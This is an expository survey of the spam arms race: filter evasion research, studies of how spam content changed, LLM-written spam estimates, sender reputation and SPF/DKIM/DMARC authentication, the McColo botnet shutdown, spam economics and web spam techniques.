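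In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli used the game model of Dalvi and colleagues to test choosing between filters at random. Two years later they wrote that the model's unrealistic assumptions had kept their results from leading to clear conclusions. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) notes that most research on robust classifiers still used models with no random element.

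### Averaging out random answers

Lowd and Meek had objected to a simpler kind of randomness, deliberate wrong answers, because an attacker can average them out by repeating each query. If the filter reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random, the majority of nine answers is wrong only 2 percent of the time, and the majority of 15 only 0.4 percent. Repeating every query 15 times would increase a First-N search against naive Bayes from about 3,100 queries to about 46,000, which is still fewer than the Best-N search needed without any noise. The filter would also block a fifth of all legitimate mail.

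The filter could give random answers only to messages that score near the threshold, which would cause fewer mistakes. Lowd and Meek wrote that this might help the attacker. If he gets different answers for the same message, he knows it is near the threshold, and he needs such messages to find good words.

Their objection does not apply to a passive attack, in which the spammer gets no answers to average. It is also weaker if the provider limits or watches for test messages, because identical copies are easy to spot. A filter could also calculate its "random" answer from the message's text and a secret key, so that identical copies always got the same answer, but the attacker could easily get around this by varying an unimportant word in each copy.

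Spammers find it harder to use averaging against a filter that is chosen at random from several different ones. By sending repeated queries, a spammer can learn that half of the filters accept his message, but not which one will judge the next copy. To be sure of delivery, he needs a disguise that gets past all of them, which may cost him more sales than a disguise for one. But a spammer who sends millions of copies doesn't need to be sure that each will arrive, and he may be satisfied with a disguise that gets half of them delivered if it costs him few sales.

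### Retraining when the filter declines

Jorgensen and colleagues considered it a major advantage that their filter did not need frequent retraining. Retraining worked well for most of the other filters, though. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam greatly reduced the effect of 500 added words in the test. But the attacker kept using words from the same list, as in Lowd and Meek's retraining test.

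Retraining also requires people to label new mail. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) presents an ensemble of classifiers that detects when its own accuracy may be falling and retrains itself without new labels from people. In tests on real data from blogs, where spammers also post, it remained accurate while retraining much less often than a filter on a fixed schedule.

The spam in those tests changed over time, but the spammers were not reacting to this ensemble. Without human labels, the ensemble has to rely on its own classifiers' decisions, so a new trick that fooled all of them might go undetected. A spammer who could fool most of them might even get his messages into the training data labeled as legitimate.

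### Use in working filters

There is little public evidence that any mail service adopted these designs. The patent *Combining resilient classifiers* describes an ensemble of support vector machines trained on small random subsets of data and gives spam as an example, but a patent does not show that anyone ran the system on real mail.

SpamAssassin's developers, however, had arrived at even weights on their own. A learning program proposed weights for the filter's several hundred tests, and the developers adjusted them by hand because they did not trust the learned values to withstand spammers. Biggio and colleagues compared the result with weights learned from the TREC 2007 mail:

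| Source of the weights | Evenness (E) | Share of maximum area, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's developers | 0.601 | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.200 | 98.4% |
| Support vector machine | 0.147 | 98.3% |
| Average of 20 support vector machines, each using 30% of the tests | 0.434 | 96.8% |

The developers had given up about one percentage point of accuracy for much more even weights. Against an attacker who knew the weights, the developers' set held up far better than that of either single learned filter. When the attacker changed many test results, some of the averaged filters did as well as the developers' set or better. The simulation gave the attacker an advantage by letting him change any test result, since a real spammer may find it harder to repair a suspicious header than to add a word.

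The single learned filters did about as well as the hand-tuned one against an attacker who knew the weights only roughly, and better against one who guessed them at random. But SpamAssassin's weights were public, so spammers didn't need to guess.

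## How spam content changed in response to filters

Models of adversarial classification assume that spammers change their messages when a filter begins to block them. Spammers sometimes did, but spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Researchers tried to separate the two kinds of change by comparing spam collected over many years.

### Spam as a moving target

Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), argued that researchers were wrong to treat spam as a fixed set of texts. In one man's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32 to 90 percent within a single month, and a filter that does best when 80 percent of mail is spam may not do best at 40 percent. Topics changed too. Fawcett searched spam from 2002 for words that were far more common in one week than in the rest of the year. "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in the eighteenth week, during a wave of bank-transfer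 scams, and "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, spam for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men surged and then quickly died away.

None of these changes was a reaction to filters. Fawcett described the arms race with filters as a separate cause of change, and urged researchers to collect spam over long periods to study both. He warned that the existing archives had not been designed for research. They often held all the spam sent to a whole site, including spam sent to decoy addresses set up to attract it, so their volume was a poor guide to an ordinary user's mail.

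Microsoft had better data, collected from a hundred thousand Hotmail volunteers. *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) describes the collection. In a talk the same year, Hulten compared two samples of Hotmail spam taken about a year apart. According to notes on a wiki of the Apache Software Foundation, which runs the SpamAssassin project, advertisements for Viagra and similar products rose from 17 to 34 percent of spam, while graphic pornography fell from 13 to 7 percent. The average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73.

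The change in products could explain part of that rise, because spammers selling Viagra had more reason than most to disguise words, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The share of drug advertisements grew by 17 percentage points, so each additional one would have needed about 2.4 more tricks than the message it replaced to raise the average by 0.40. Spammers were probably also adding tricks to the same kinds of advertisement, though the evidence comes from only two samples.

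### Tricks that died out and tricks that persisted

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) tracked individual tricks instead of an average. They ran one version of SpamAssassin, released in 2005, on roughly 1.4 million messages from SpamArchive, which supplied 38,889 a month for about three years. Each of the filter's tests checks for one feature, such as a subject line with illegal characters, so the share of a month's spam that matched a test shows how common that feature was. Because the version stayed the same, any change in the share came from a change in the spam. The method could not detect tricks that SpamAssassin's developers had not yet noticed.

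Pu and Webb sorted 495 tests by the shape of their curves. They called a trick extinct if its use fell to or near zero during the study, and co-existent if spammers were still using it steadily at the end, even though a filter could detect it. The remaining curves were too variable or mixed to fit either description.

In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages that South African servers received between July 2003 and August 2007.

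| Pattern | Tests, SpamArchive | Tests, South African mail |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existent | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Variable or mixed | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Both studies classed about half of the tests as extinct, but differences in method make this agreement less meaningful than it seems. Pu and Webb had not published their procedure for sorting the curves, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counted a trick as extinct if it had never appeared in their mail. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which had kept only 383 of the roughly 800 tests in the older one.

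Spammers may still use a trick in a different form after a filter's test for it stops matching spam. Irwin and Friedman suggested that every test eventually stops matching because spammers alter the trick it looks for. For example, a test for "V1agra" can stop matching while other disguised spellings of the drug's name remain as common as ever.

A trick may also persist because it still works on some recipients. Suppose 30 percent of a spammer's list is behind an old filter that nobody updates, which the trick defeats, and the rest is behind a new filter that would block the message with or without the trick. The spammer reaches 30 percent of his list if he keeps the trick and nobody if he drops it. Keeping it takes no extra effort once it is part of his mailing software. It hurts him only if it causes a filter to block a message that would otherwise have arrived, and matching one rule is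 often not enough to make SpamAssassin do that.

### Old filters on new spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues varied the filter as well as the spam in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off blocklists and other outside checks, whose past contents they could not always recover. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter collected at decoy addresses. They say Pu and Webb used the same collection, but Fawcett lists SpamArchive and Guenter's archive as separate sources.

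For each release, Calais Guerra and colleagues counted how many of its new rules the average spam message matched. The number peaked around the release and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. They concluded that spammers notice when a filter detects a trick and then use that trick less. The change was sharpest for the 2007 release, which matched more rules than any other release in over 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but in less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007, the year it came out.

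This is weaker evidence of a reaction than it looks. Developers write rules for whatever spam is common at the time, and most kinds of spam become less common eventually. The number of matches would therefore rise before a release and fall after it even if spammers ignored SpamAssassin.

The change between 2006 and 2007 may also come partly from how Guenter collected spam. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), report that one of his decoys was a wildcard address, which accepts mail sent to any name at a domain. The address received more and more copies of the same spam until he disabled it after 2006. A single mailing could have made up much of the 2006 spam and then disappeared from the archive.

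The history of words split by HTML shows how hard it is to link a trick's decline to one filter. The trick spread in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters that could detect the trick. Calais Guerra and colleagues supported this explanation by noting that SpamAssassin's rules against HTML obfuscation first appeared in the 2004 release. But that release came out in June, about six months after the decline began, so its rules cannot have started the decline. Other filters may have, since POPFile was already undoing the trick in 2003.

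### Tricks, mistakes and sending software

Calais Guerra and colleagues also compared how common each feature was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. These are some of the largest changes:

| Feature | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
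| Sending computer's name suggests a home connection | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer's name is made from its numeric address | 2% | 9% |

Many of these features, such as invalid dates and message numbers, were mistakes in the programs that sent spam rather than tricks. One correction to a popular program could remove them from a great deal of spam. The programmer may have made that correction because of filters, or spammers may simply have moved to newer software. Subject lines in capitals are a better example of a possible reaction to filters, because each spammer could easily stop using them.

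Of the ten features that the researchers list as persistent, five concern the name a computer gives when it connects to a mail server. Names like those in the last two rows are typical of home computers, which spammers were increasingly hijacking to form botnets. These features therefore probably became common because of botnets, not because spammers found that they worked against filters. Illegal characters may not have been meant to evade filters either, since a subject line in Chinese or Japanese contains them if the sender's program does not encode it properly.

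### Several generations of spam at once

Calais Guerra and colleagues then grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The figures are the percentages of each group that the releases classified as spam.

| Share of all spam | 2002 and 2003 releases | 2004 and 2005 releases | 2007 release | 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57–79 | 83–88 | 98 | 97 |
| 36% | 6–7 | 2–22 | 100 | 99 |
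| 12% | 18–20 | 1–2 | 0 | 100 |
| 11% | 15–17 | 2 | 33 | 0 |

The researchers thought the largest group was classic spam, which mentioned "Viagra" or "pill" without disguise. It still made up about 20 percent of spam at the end of the study, eight years after the release of a filter that caught most of it. The 36 percent of messages that only the last two SpamAssassin releases caught reliably also persisted. They became the most common kind around 2004 and were still almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began detecting them.

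Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that a filter faces many spammers at different stages, some quick to adopt new tricks and others still using old mailing software. The game described by Dalvi and colleagues has only one spammer, who always makes the best response to the filter. A filter designed for such an opponent could stop checking for old tricks too soon. SpamAssassin's developers removed 253 rules when they prepared the 2009 release, and in 2010 the share of spam for which the 2007 release was the best detector rose again. Calais Guerra and colleagues therefore suggested combining old and new filters, but they ran the old ones only on spam and did not measure how much legitimate mail the combination would block.

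In a 2004 study, Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. He reduced SpamAssassin's results for 2,500 messages to two composite measures. One stayed constant over time and held 70 percent of the original information, while the other changed and held 16 percent. His sample was small, but the persistence of classic spam fits his view that spam evolves slowly.

### Changes in products and language

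Wang, Irani and Pu studied 5.1 million messages from Guenter's archive, dating from 1998 to mid-2013, using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Business offers were the most common topic until 2004. Later leading topics included software, adult products, free goods, newsletters and medicines. By 2013 the most common topic was account information, which included fake notices from social networks. Such changes follow what people can be persuaded to buy or click on, and they would make an old word-counting filter less accurate even if no spammer had tried to evade it.

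A change of language can look like a new topic. One of the most frequent words in June 2008 was "dass", which is German for "that" and appeared alongside "kinder", "angst" and "euro". Wang and colleagues took it to be the name of a defence system for fighter aircraft, but the archive had more likely received a batch of spam in German.

The archive may also have missed most of the boom in image spam. The researchers found image attachments in less than 5 percent of its spam throughout the fifteen years, far below the shares that Fumera and colleagues and Symantec reported for 2006 and early 2007, though they may have counted image spam differently. A single archive is therefore a risky basis for conclusions about how spam as a whole reacted to filters.

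Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, asked how quickly a filter goes out of date. He trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year of Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter trained on spam from 2000 was much less accurate on spam sent after 2001, perhaps because it had few messages to learn from. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate on spam from every year.

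That result is weak evidence that spam hardly changed after 2005, because all the legitimate mail in the test came from Enron, and a filter could do well on any year just by recognising the company's mail. The learned weights suggest that this happened. "Dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail, and most of the strongest signs of spam were character encodings, including one for Japanese. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda thought spammers might have adopted new encodings to evade filters, but acknowledged that the Enron mail could have produced this pattern.

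He also simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights and altered each new batch of spam to get past it. When the spammer removed words, the best filter was one retrained on all the altered spam so far, not just the latest batch. He set the spammer's penalty for each change at random, so the size of the effect means little, but the result supports keeping older altered spam in the training data.

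### Spam written by language models

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, spammers have been able to use language models to write their messages. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that language models wrote at least 51 percent of spam in April 2025. The share was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

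Nobody can know for certain who or what wrote a given email. The researchers ran three detectors and relied on the most precise one for their estimate. They assumed that people had written all the emails from before ChatGPT's release, so any of these that a detector flagged was a false positive. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves, to see how many machine-written ones each detector missed. If a detector flags a share m of the mail, wrongly flags a share f of human writing and recognises a share t of machine writing, then

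true share = (m − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written spam and catches 80 percent of machine-written spam. If it flags 51 percent of all spam, the true machine-written share is 63 percent. A precise detector that misses some machine-written mail therefore gives a cautious estimate. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) calls the false positive rate reliable but does not state it. The calibration also assumes that human spammers still write as they did in 2022.

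The study's sample consisted of emails that Barracuda's filters had caught, so it could not show whether machine-written spam gets past filters more often. Barracuda states only that the more formal style and better grammar "likely help" such emails avoid detection. The lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic, for *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly used AI to evade spam filters and reduce mistakes. In a statement from Columbia Engineering, he emphasised the better writing and said attackers had not changed their strategies. The machine-written emails were no more urgent in tone than the others.

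Some of the spam messages were reworded versions of one another, which is the best sign that spammers were trying to evade filters. Rewording gets messages past signature filters, as adding random characters did in the 1990s, but it leaves no odd text for a filter to learn. A spammer might also send several versions to see which sells best, and Barracuda suggests that attackers were rewording messages for both reasons.

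A controlled test suggests that rewording may help spam evade filters. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint on phishing emails before and after language models rephrased them, and concluded that the rephrased emails posed a challenge for these filters. Researchers, not criminals, produced the rephrased versions. For real spam, an MIT Technology Review article that Barracuda (2026) publicised in February still relied on the figure for April 2025.

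## Sender reputation, authentication and the containment of email spam

Odd spellings, good words and pictures all change a message's content, which doesn't help a spammer if a provider blocks the message because of who sent it. Providers may therefore have contained email spam by learning to judge senders, without ever needing a classifier that could withstand evasion. Buchheit (2007), the creator of Gmail, came close to this view in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, arguing that a good reputation system could reliably deliver mail from high-volume senders who don't spam, so nobody needed to charge them for guaranteed delivery.

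Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, put spam at less than 0.1 percent of the email in the average Gmail inbox. VentureBeat reported that less than 0.05 percent of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Both figures come from Google and have not been independently checked.

### From blocklists to reputation scores

A blocklist classifies a sending machine's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, only as listed or unlisted. A botnet can send from thousands of home computers, each unlisted until somebody reports it. Some blocklists therefore list whole ranges of home connections in advance, since few people run a mail server at home. Much spam comes from addresses that send only briefly, while much legitimate mail comes from addresses used for years, so a long record of good mail is more informative than an absence of complaints.

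Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Gmail kept such records for domains, the part of an email address after the @ sign. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarised the method:

1. Gmail works out which domain sent the message, using SPF and DomainKeys, an early form of DKIM. If the domain hasn't published the necessary record, Gmail guesses from the sending machine's address whether it belongs to that domain.
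2. It gives the domain a reputation between 0 (all spam) and 100 (no spam). The score depends on how Gmail classified the domain's earlier messages and how often users marked them as spam or not spam.
3. It blocks the message if the score is below a threshold such as 5, and delivers it if the score is above another, such as 80. A statistical filter classifies everything in between.

Most domains scored below 5 or above 80. In a passage that Buchheit quotes, Taylor put most legitimate domains between 90 and 100, and eBay at 98.2. Many of the messages with scores in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with careless habits. Rewording a message doesn't help a spammer whose domain scores near 0, but it can still help one whose domain scores in the middle, where a domain with no record presumably starts.

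### What a good history costs

A simplified score shows why a sending history is hard to replace. Suppose a domain's score is the percentage of its messages that were not spam. To stay at 80, the domain has to send four wanted messages for every spam. A spammer with a million advertisements to send would therefore need to send four million other messages that recipients wanted, or at least did not complain about. Rewording an advertisement to get past a content filter takes only an afternoon, however many copies he sends.

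A spammer could instead take over a domain that already had a good record. A domain that had sent a million wanted messages could send 250,000 spam messages before this simplified score fell to 80. The real number was probably much smaller, since Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that reputations could change very quickly. Once the score collapsed, the spammer needed another domain.

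Spammers look for cheaper ways to get a good record. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, Wong expected them to buy their own domains, reuse expired ones and try to deceive reputation services. *The Cat-and-Mouse War of Email Sender Reputation*, by Namefi, a company that sells domains, describes a trade in old domains and "warm-up" networks that imitate a good sending history. A new domain may not give a spammer a fresh start, because Gmail links the different domains that one sender uses, according to Word to the Wise's *Domain Reputation*.

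### SPF, DKIM and DMARC on a forged message

A domain's reputation is useful only if other people can't send mail in its name, but email originally let a sender write any address in the "From" line. Suppose a spammer uses a hijacked home computer to send a message with service@bank.example in that line. The reader sees this address, but the message also has a second sender address, the envelope sender, to which the receiving server would return a bounce.

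SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending machine. The bank publishes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the envelope sender's domain and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. If the spammer writes bank.example on the envelope, SPF fails. But if he writes his own domain, pills.example, and adds the home computer he is sending from to that domain's list, SPF passes and the reader still sees the bank's name.

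DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) authenticates email with a digital signature. A bank's server, for example, computes a hash of the text and the main headers, signs it with a private key, and adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the message. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS record and uses it to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. A spammer can't sign as bank.example without the bank's key, but he can produce a valid signature for a domain he controls, such as pills.example.

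DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of these checks to have passed for the domain in the From line, which is the one the reader sees. In this case the From line contains bank.example, but both checks passed for pills.example, so DMARC fails. The receiving server then looks up the bank's published policy for such messages, which may be to take no action, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

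| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own mail | pass | pass | pass |
| Forged, with the bank's domain on the envelope | fail | no signature | fail |
| Forged, with the spammer's domain on the envelope and signature | pass | pass | fail |
| Sent from the spammer's own bank-help.example | pass | pass | pass |

The last message passes every check because the spammer owns bank-help.example. The checks establish which domain is responsible for a message but don't test whether the domain's owner is honest.

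Gmail's early figures suggest that passing authentication was, by itself, only weak evidence that a message was legitimate. According to Metro, Gmail could authenticate 74 percent of legitimate mail and about 40 percent of spam, including its guesses. In a naive Bayes filter, a pass would therefore have a weight of ln(0.40/0.74), or −0.62, compared with −2.20 for the word "tomorrow" in Carpinter and Hunt's example.

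Authentication is still useful against spammers who adopt it. An article in eWeek argued that these spammers were "playing right into our hands", because a reputation service could then keep a record under their names. *Tracking Email Reputation for Authenticated Sender Identities* (2008) likewise recognizes that identity does not guarantee good practice, and describes a shared reputation system with a plug-in for SpamAssassin.

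A mistake in an SPF record can also give a company a spammer's reputation. Word to the Wise's *Bad SPF can hurt your reputation* (2015) describes a company that meant to authorise 8 IP addresses but, through a typing error, authorised 16,777,216. Spammers were using some of the extra addresses. Gmail received a large volume of authenticated spam from the company's domain and began sending its legitimate mail to the spam folder.

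### The disconnection of McColo

Blocking a sender's mail leaves his machines running. On 11 November 2008, internet providers went further and cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company. McColo hosted the machines that controlled botnets. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008), these botnets sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam. Most of the spam did not come from McColo itself, as Schneier clarified in *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* (2008).

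Spam fell at once when the hosting service McColo was shut down. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* reported an estimate by the security company IronPort that spam dropped 41 percent, from 190 billion messages a day in October to a rate of 112 billion. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60 percent. The shutdown was almost certainly the cause, because McColo's bots started sending again when it briefly regained a connection.

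Other estimates of the fall ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the low ones probably came from people who counted spam after blocklists had already rejected much of it. Figures from one British internet provider support this explanation. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) reports that the provider discarded up to 900,000 messages a day addressed to people who didn't exist before the disconnection, and about 50,000 afterwards. Its blocklist rejections also fell proportionately more than total spam. McColo's botnets had evidently sent a lot of spam that was easy to block, so email users gained less than the totals suggest.

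The disconnection reduced spam for only three or four months, because the botnets soon found other hosting providers. A month after the disconnection, IronPort estimated that spam was at less than half its old level, and another company, MessageLabs, estimated two thirds. The German filtering company Eleven dated the full recovery to the first week of February 2009, according to Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009). Google's data, reported in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), showed it in the second half of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87 percent of the regions that sent spam had sent less for a time, but that the volume had returned to its earlier level.

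### Sales per message and the banks behind them

Spammers had good reason to rebuild, though each message earned them very little. In March and April 2008, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often spam leads to a sale, which they reported in *Spamalytics*. They infiltrated the Storm botnet and altered almost 500 million messages so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of the spammer's website that the researchers controlled (CircleID, 2008). They counted a sale when a visitor tried to buy something there.

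One of the three campaigns sent 347.6 million drug advertisements in 19 days. Buytaert, in *Spamalytics*, repeats the BBC's figure of one sale for every 12.5 million emails, which works out to about 28 sales. That is 0.08 sales per million emails, compared with the 15 responses per million that Graham had given as a low estimate.

The rate is low partly because it counts every message sent, including those that filters stopped. In a campaign of fake electronic postcards, receiving servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. Kreibich and colleagues found that only 4 percent of Storm's failed deliveries occurred while the sender was transmitting the text. Most refusals must therefore have depended on the sending machine or a dead address, before the server had received any of the text. This is good evidence that judging senders mattered, although a content filter could still move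 an accepted message to the spam folder.

The BBC reported an estimated annual revenue of more than $3.5 million for the Storm botnet. Kanich and colleagues had altered only about 1.5 percent of Storm's output and recorded 28 sales, from which they extrapolated that the whole botnet would have made about 98 sales a day, worth roughly $100 each. Chance alone could have changed the count of 28 by a third. These figures imply revenue of about $8 per million messages, whereas the bulk mailing service of the late 1990s had charged nearly $2,000 to send that many. At such rates, spam was profitable only for people who could send it almost for free, and even a small additional cost per message could have made it unprofitable.

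Blocking payments can also make spam unprofitable. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* (2011) reports that three banks handled most of the sales. According to the project's page at ICIR, an internet research centre, one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60 percent of the purchases. A spammer can cheaply replace a blocked domain or a lost bot, but a merchant who loses his bank must find another that will accept him.

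The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to the accounts of known spammers. Discover noted that this raised civil liberties questions, but also that similar restrictions already applied to online gambling. The purchases showed where such a measure could work but did not test it. The measure would affect only spam that sells goods by card, since a phisher who steals passwords doesn't need a merchant account.

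### Reputation depends on classifying messages

Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen called the fight against spam "a success story of real-world machine learning", although Taylor had earlier described Gmail's reputation system. A domain gets a bad reputation score because a classifier or a user has recognised its mail as spam, so if the classifier is easy to fool, the scores will be wrong too. Users' reports are also judgments of content, and spammers can falsify them.

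Spammers can also send from domains that already have good reputations. Taylor and colleagues report that as providers relied more on authentication, spammers moved to reputable free email services, whose outgoing mail passed SPF and DKIM. They used programs to create thousands of accounts and had people solve the CAPTCHAs, sometimes for pay. A hijacked account has the same advantage. Providers can't block all mail from a large webmail service, so they have to examine the message or the individual account.

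Google has also kept developing classifiers that resist evasion. Google (2023) describes RETVec, a program that converts text into numbers for a classifier and is designed to tolerate look-alike letters, invisible characters and other alterations. Google claims that adding it to Gmail's spam classifier raised the detection rate by 38 percent and cut false positives by 19.4 percent. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, claims that a new language model trained on spam, phishing and malware "alone blocks 20% more spam than before".

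Neither announcement gives the baseline for its percentage, and nobody outside Google has verified the figures. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, had already claimed that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam. A system that blocks that much can't block another 20 or 38 percent of all spam, so the gains must apply to one component or to the spam that other components missed. They could still matter a great deal, since users see the spam that gets past every other component.

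There is little outside evidence on the relative value of the two methods. Biggio and colleagues' 2007 tests on image spam did not show whether SpamAssassin's network checks or its naive Bayes component contributed more, and SpamAssassin had no record of senders comparable to Gmail's.

Reputation and classification probably work best together, because reputation lets a provider use what it learns from one message to judge the next. Suppose a spammer's disguise is good enough that the classifier catches only 900 of his first 1,000 messages, and users report 60 of the 100 that arrive. Only the other 40 count in his favour, so his domain scores 4 on the simplified scale. Gmail would then block everything else he sent from it, including messages the classifier would have missed. But if the disguise almost always worked and few users complained, his domain would score high, and even his undisguised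 spam would get through.

A provider that scores senders still needs a classifier, but it can therefore manage with one that is usually right, even if that classifier can't withstand the best possible attack on every message. Google now warns against relying too much on reputation scores. OnVoard reports that Google plans to retire the pages that show senders their reputation, partly because reputation is only one of many factors in delivery.

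### Rules for bulk senders since 2024

In October 2023, Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Kumaran argued that attackers could hide among the many bulk senders who had configured their systems badly. Yahoo joined Google in imposing the rules, but Mailgun reports that Yahoo sets no fixed number and treats anyone who regularly sends mass mailings as a bulk sender.

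Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists the main requirements:

- The sender must use both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy, though the policy may be to take no action.
- The domain in the From line must match the one that passed SPF or DKIM. Forwarded mail and mailing lists are exempt.
- Marketing messages must let recipients unsubscribe with one click.
- The share of messages that users report as spam should stay below 0.1 percent and never reach 0.3 percent. On 5,000 messages, 0.3 percent is 15 reports.

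Google began enforcing its rules in February 2024 with temporary errors, and planned to start rejecting mail gradually in April, according to its timeline from that year. Since November 2025 it has enforced the rules more strictly, with both temporary and permanent rejections, though Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the rules had not changed. Microsoft introduced its own requirements for SPF, DKIM and DMARC in mid-2025, according to PowerDMARC's *Gmail Enforcement 2025*. Spamhaus (2025) summed up the large providers' approach as "no auth, no entry", and expected it to reach small senders eventually.

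Google reserves rejection mainly for technical failures such as missing authentication. A sender who exceeds the complaint limit loses access to Google's help with delivery problems, and more of his mail goes to spam. A spammer can stay below the volume limit for bulk senders by spreading a million messages a day across 250 domains, so that each sends only 4,000. He would still have to pay for the domains and get past Gmail's filters.

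Most of the published effects concern authentication. Kumaran reported in 2023 that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 75 percent after Google began requiring some form of authentication the year before. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites later Google figures showing a further fall of 65 percent, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, in 2024. These figures don't measure a fall in spam, because unauthenticated messages decline when legitimate senders start signing their mail as well as when forgers give up.

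Wen's figures are closer to what users experience. Users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credits new security features, including the language model, but the rules for bulk senders also took effect that year, so the figure can't show which helped more.

### Spam blocked and spam sent

Providers have been much more successful at keeping spam out of inboxes than at reducing the amount sent. Kaspersky (2026), using data from its own products, classified 44.99 percent of the world's email in 2025 as spam, or about 450 of every 1,000 messages. Google claimed in 2015 that only 0.1 percent of the mail in an inbox was spam. At that rate, the 550 legitimate messages would arrive with about half a spam message on average, and the filter would have stopped the rest. These figures come from different companies and years, but they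 are consistent with Google's claim to block 99.9 percent of spam.

Google blocks around 15 billion unwanted messages a day. During one holiday season it blocked 231 billion in two weeks, according to Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*. Providers still have to pay for the equipment that receives and rejects this mail, while a spammer using hijacked computers loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message and can make up for some of the blocked messages by sending more.

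## Web spam and the contest over search rankings

Web spam consists of pages or links made to gain an undeserved place in search results. A high place brings visitors because few people look far down the list. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) cites a finding that about 80 percent of searchers look at no more than the first three batches of results.

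Search engines usually rank a page by combining a relevance score, which depends on how well its text matches the query, with an importance score, which depends largely on the links to it. In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina classified the ways of inflating each score. They counted as spam anything done to raise a page's rank without improving its true value, including much of what search engine optimisers call ethical. They estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the web's content was spam, based on three samples in which spam made up 6.9 percent of pages, 8.1 percent of pages and 18 percent of sites.

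### Stuffed words and hidden pages

A simple relevance score multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity on the web. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page and appears on 4 of the 40 pages in a collection, the page's score is 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. A spammer who adds 18 more copies of the word raises its share to 24/48 and the score to 5.

In keyword stuffing, spammers repeated a few words to rank high for one query, or dumped whole dictionaries into a page to match many queries. Dumping worked best for rare words, because few other pages competed for them. Some spammers scattered their keywords through copied news articles so that a program looking for plain repetition would miss them. They also stuffed page titles, web addresses and anchor text. Anchor text is the clickable words of a link, and search engines treat it as a description of the linked page.

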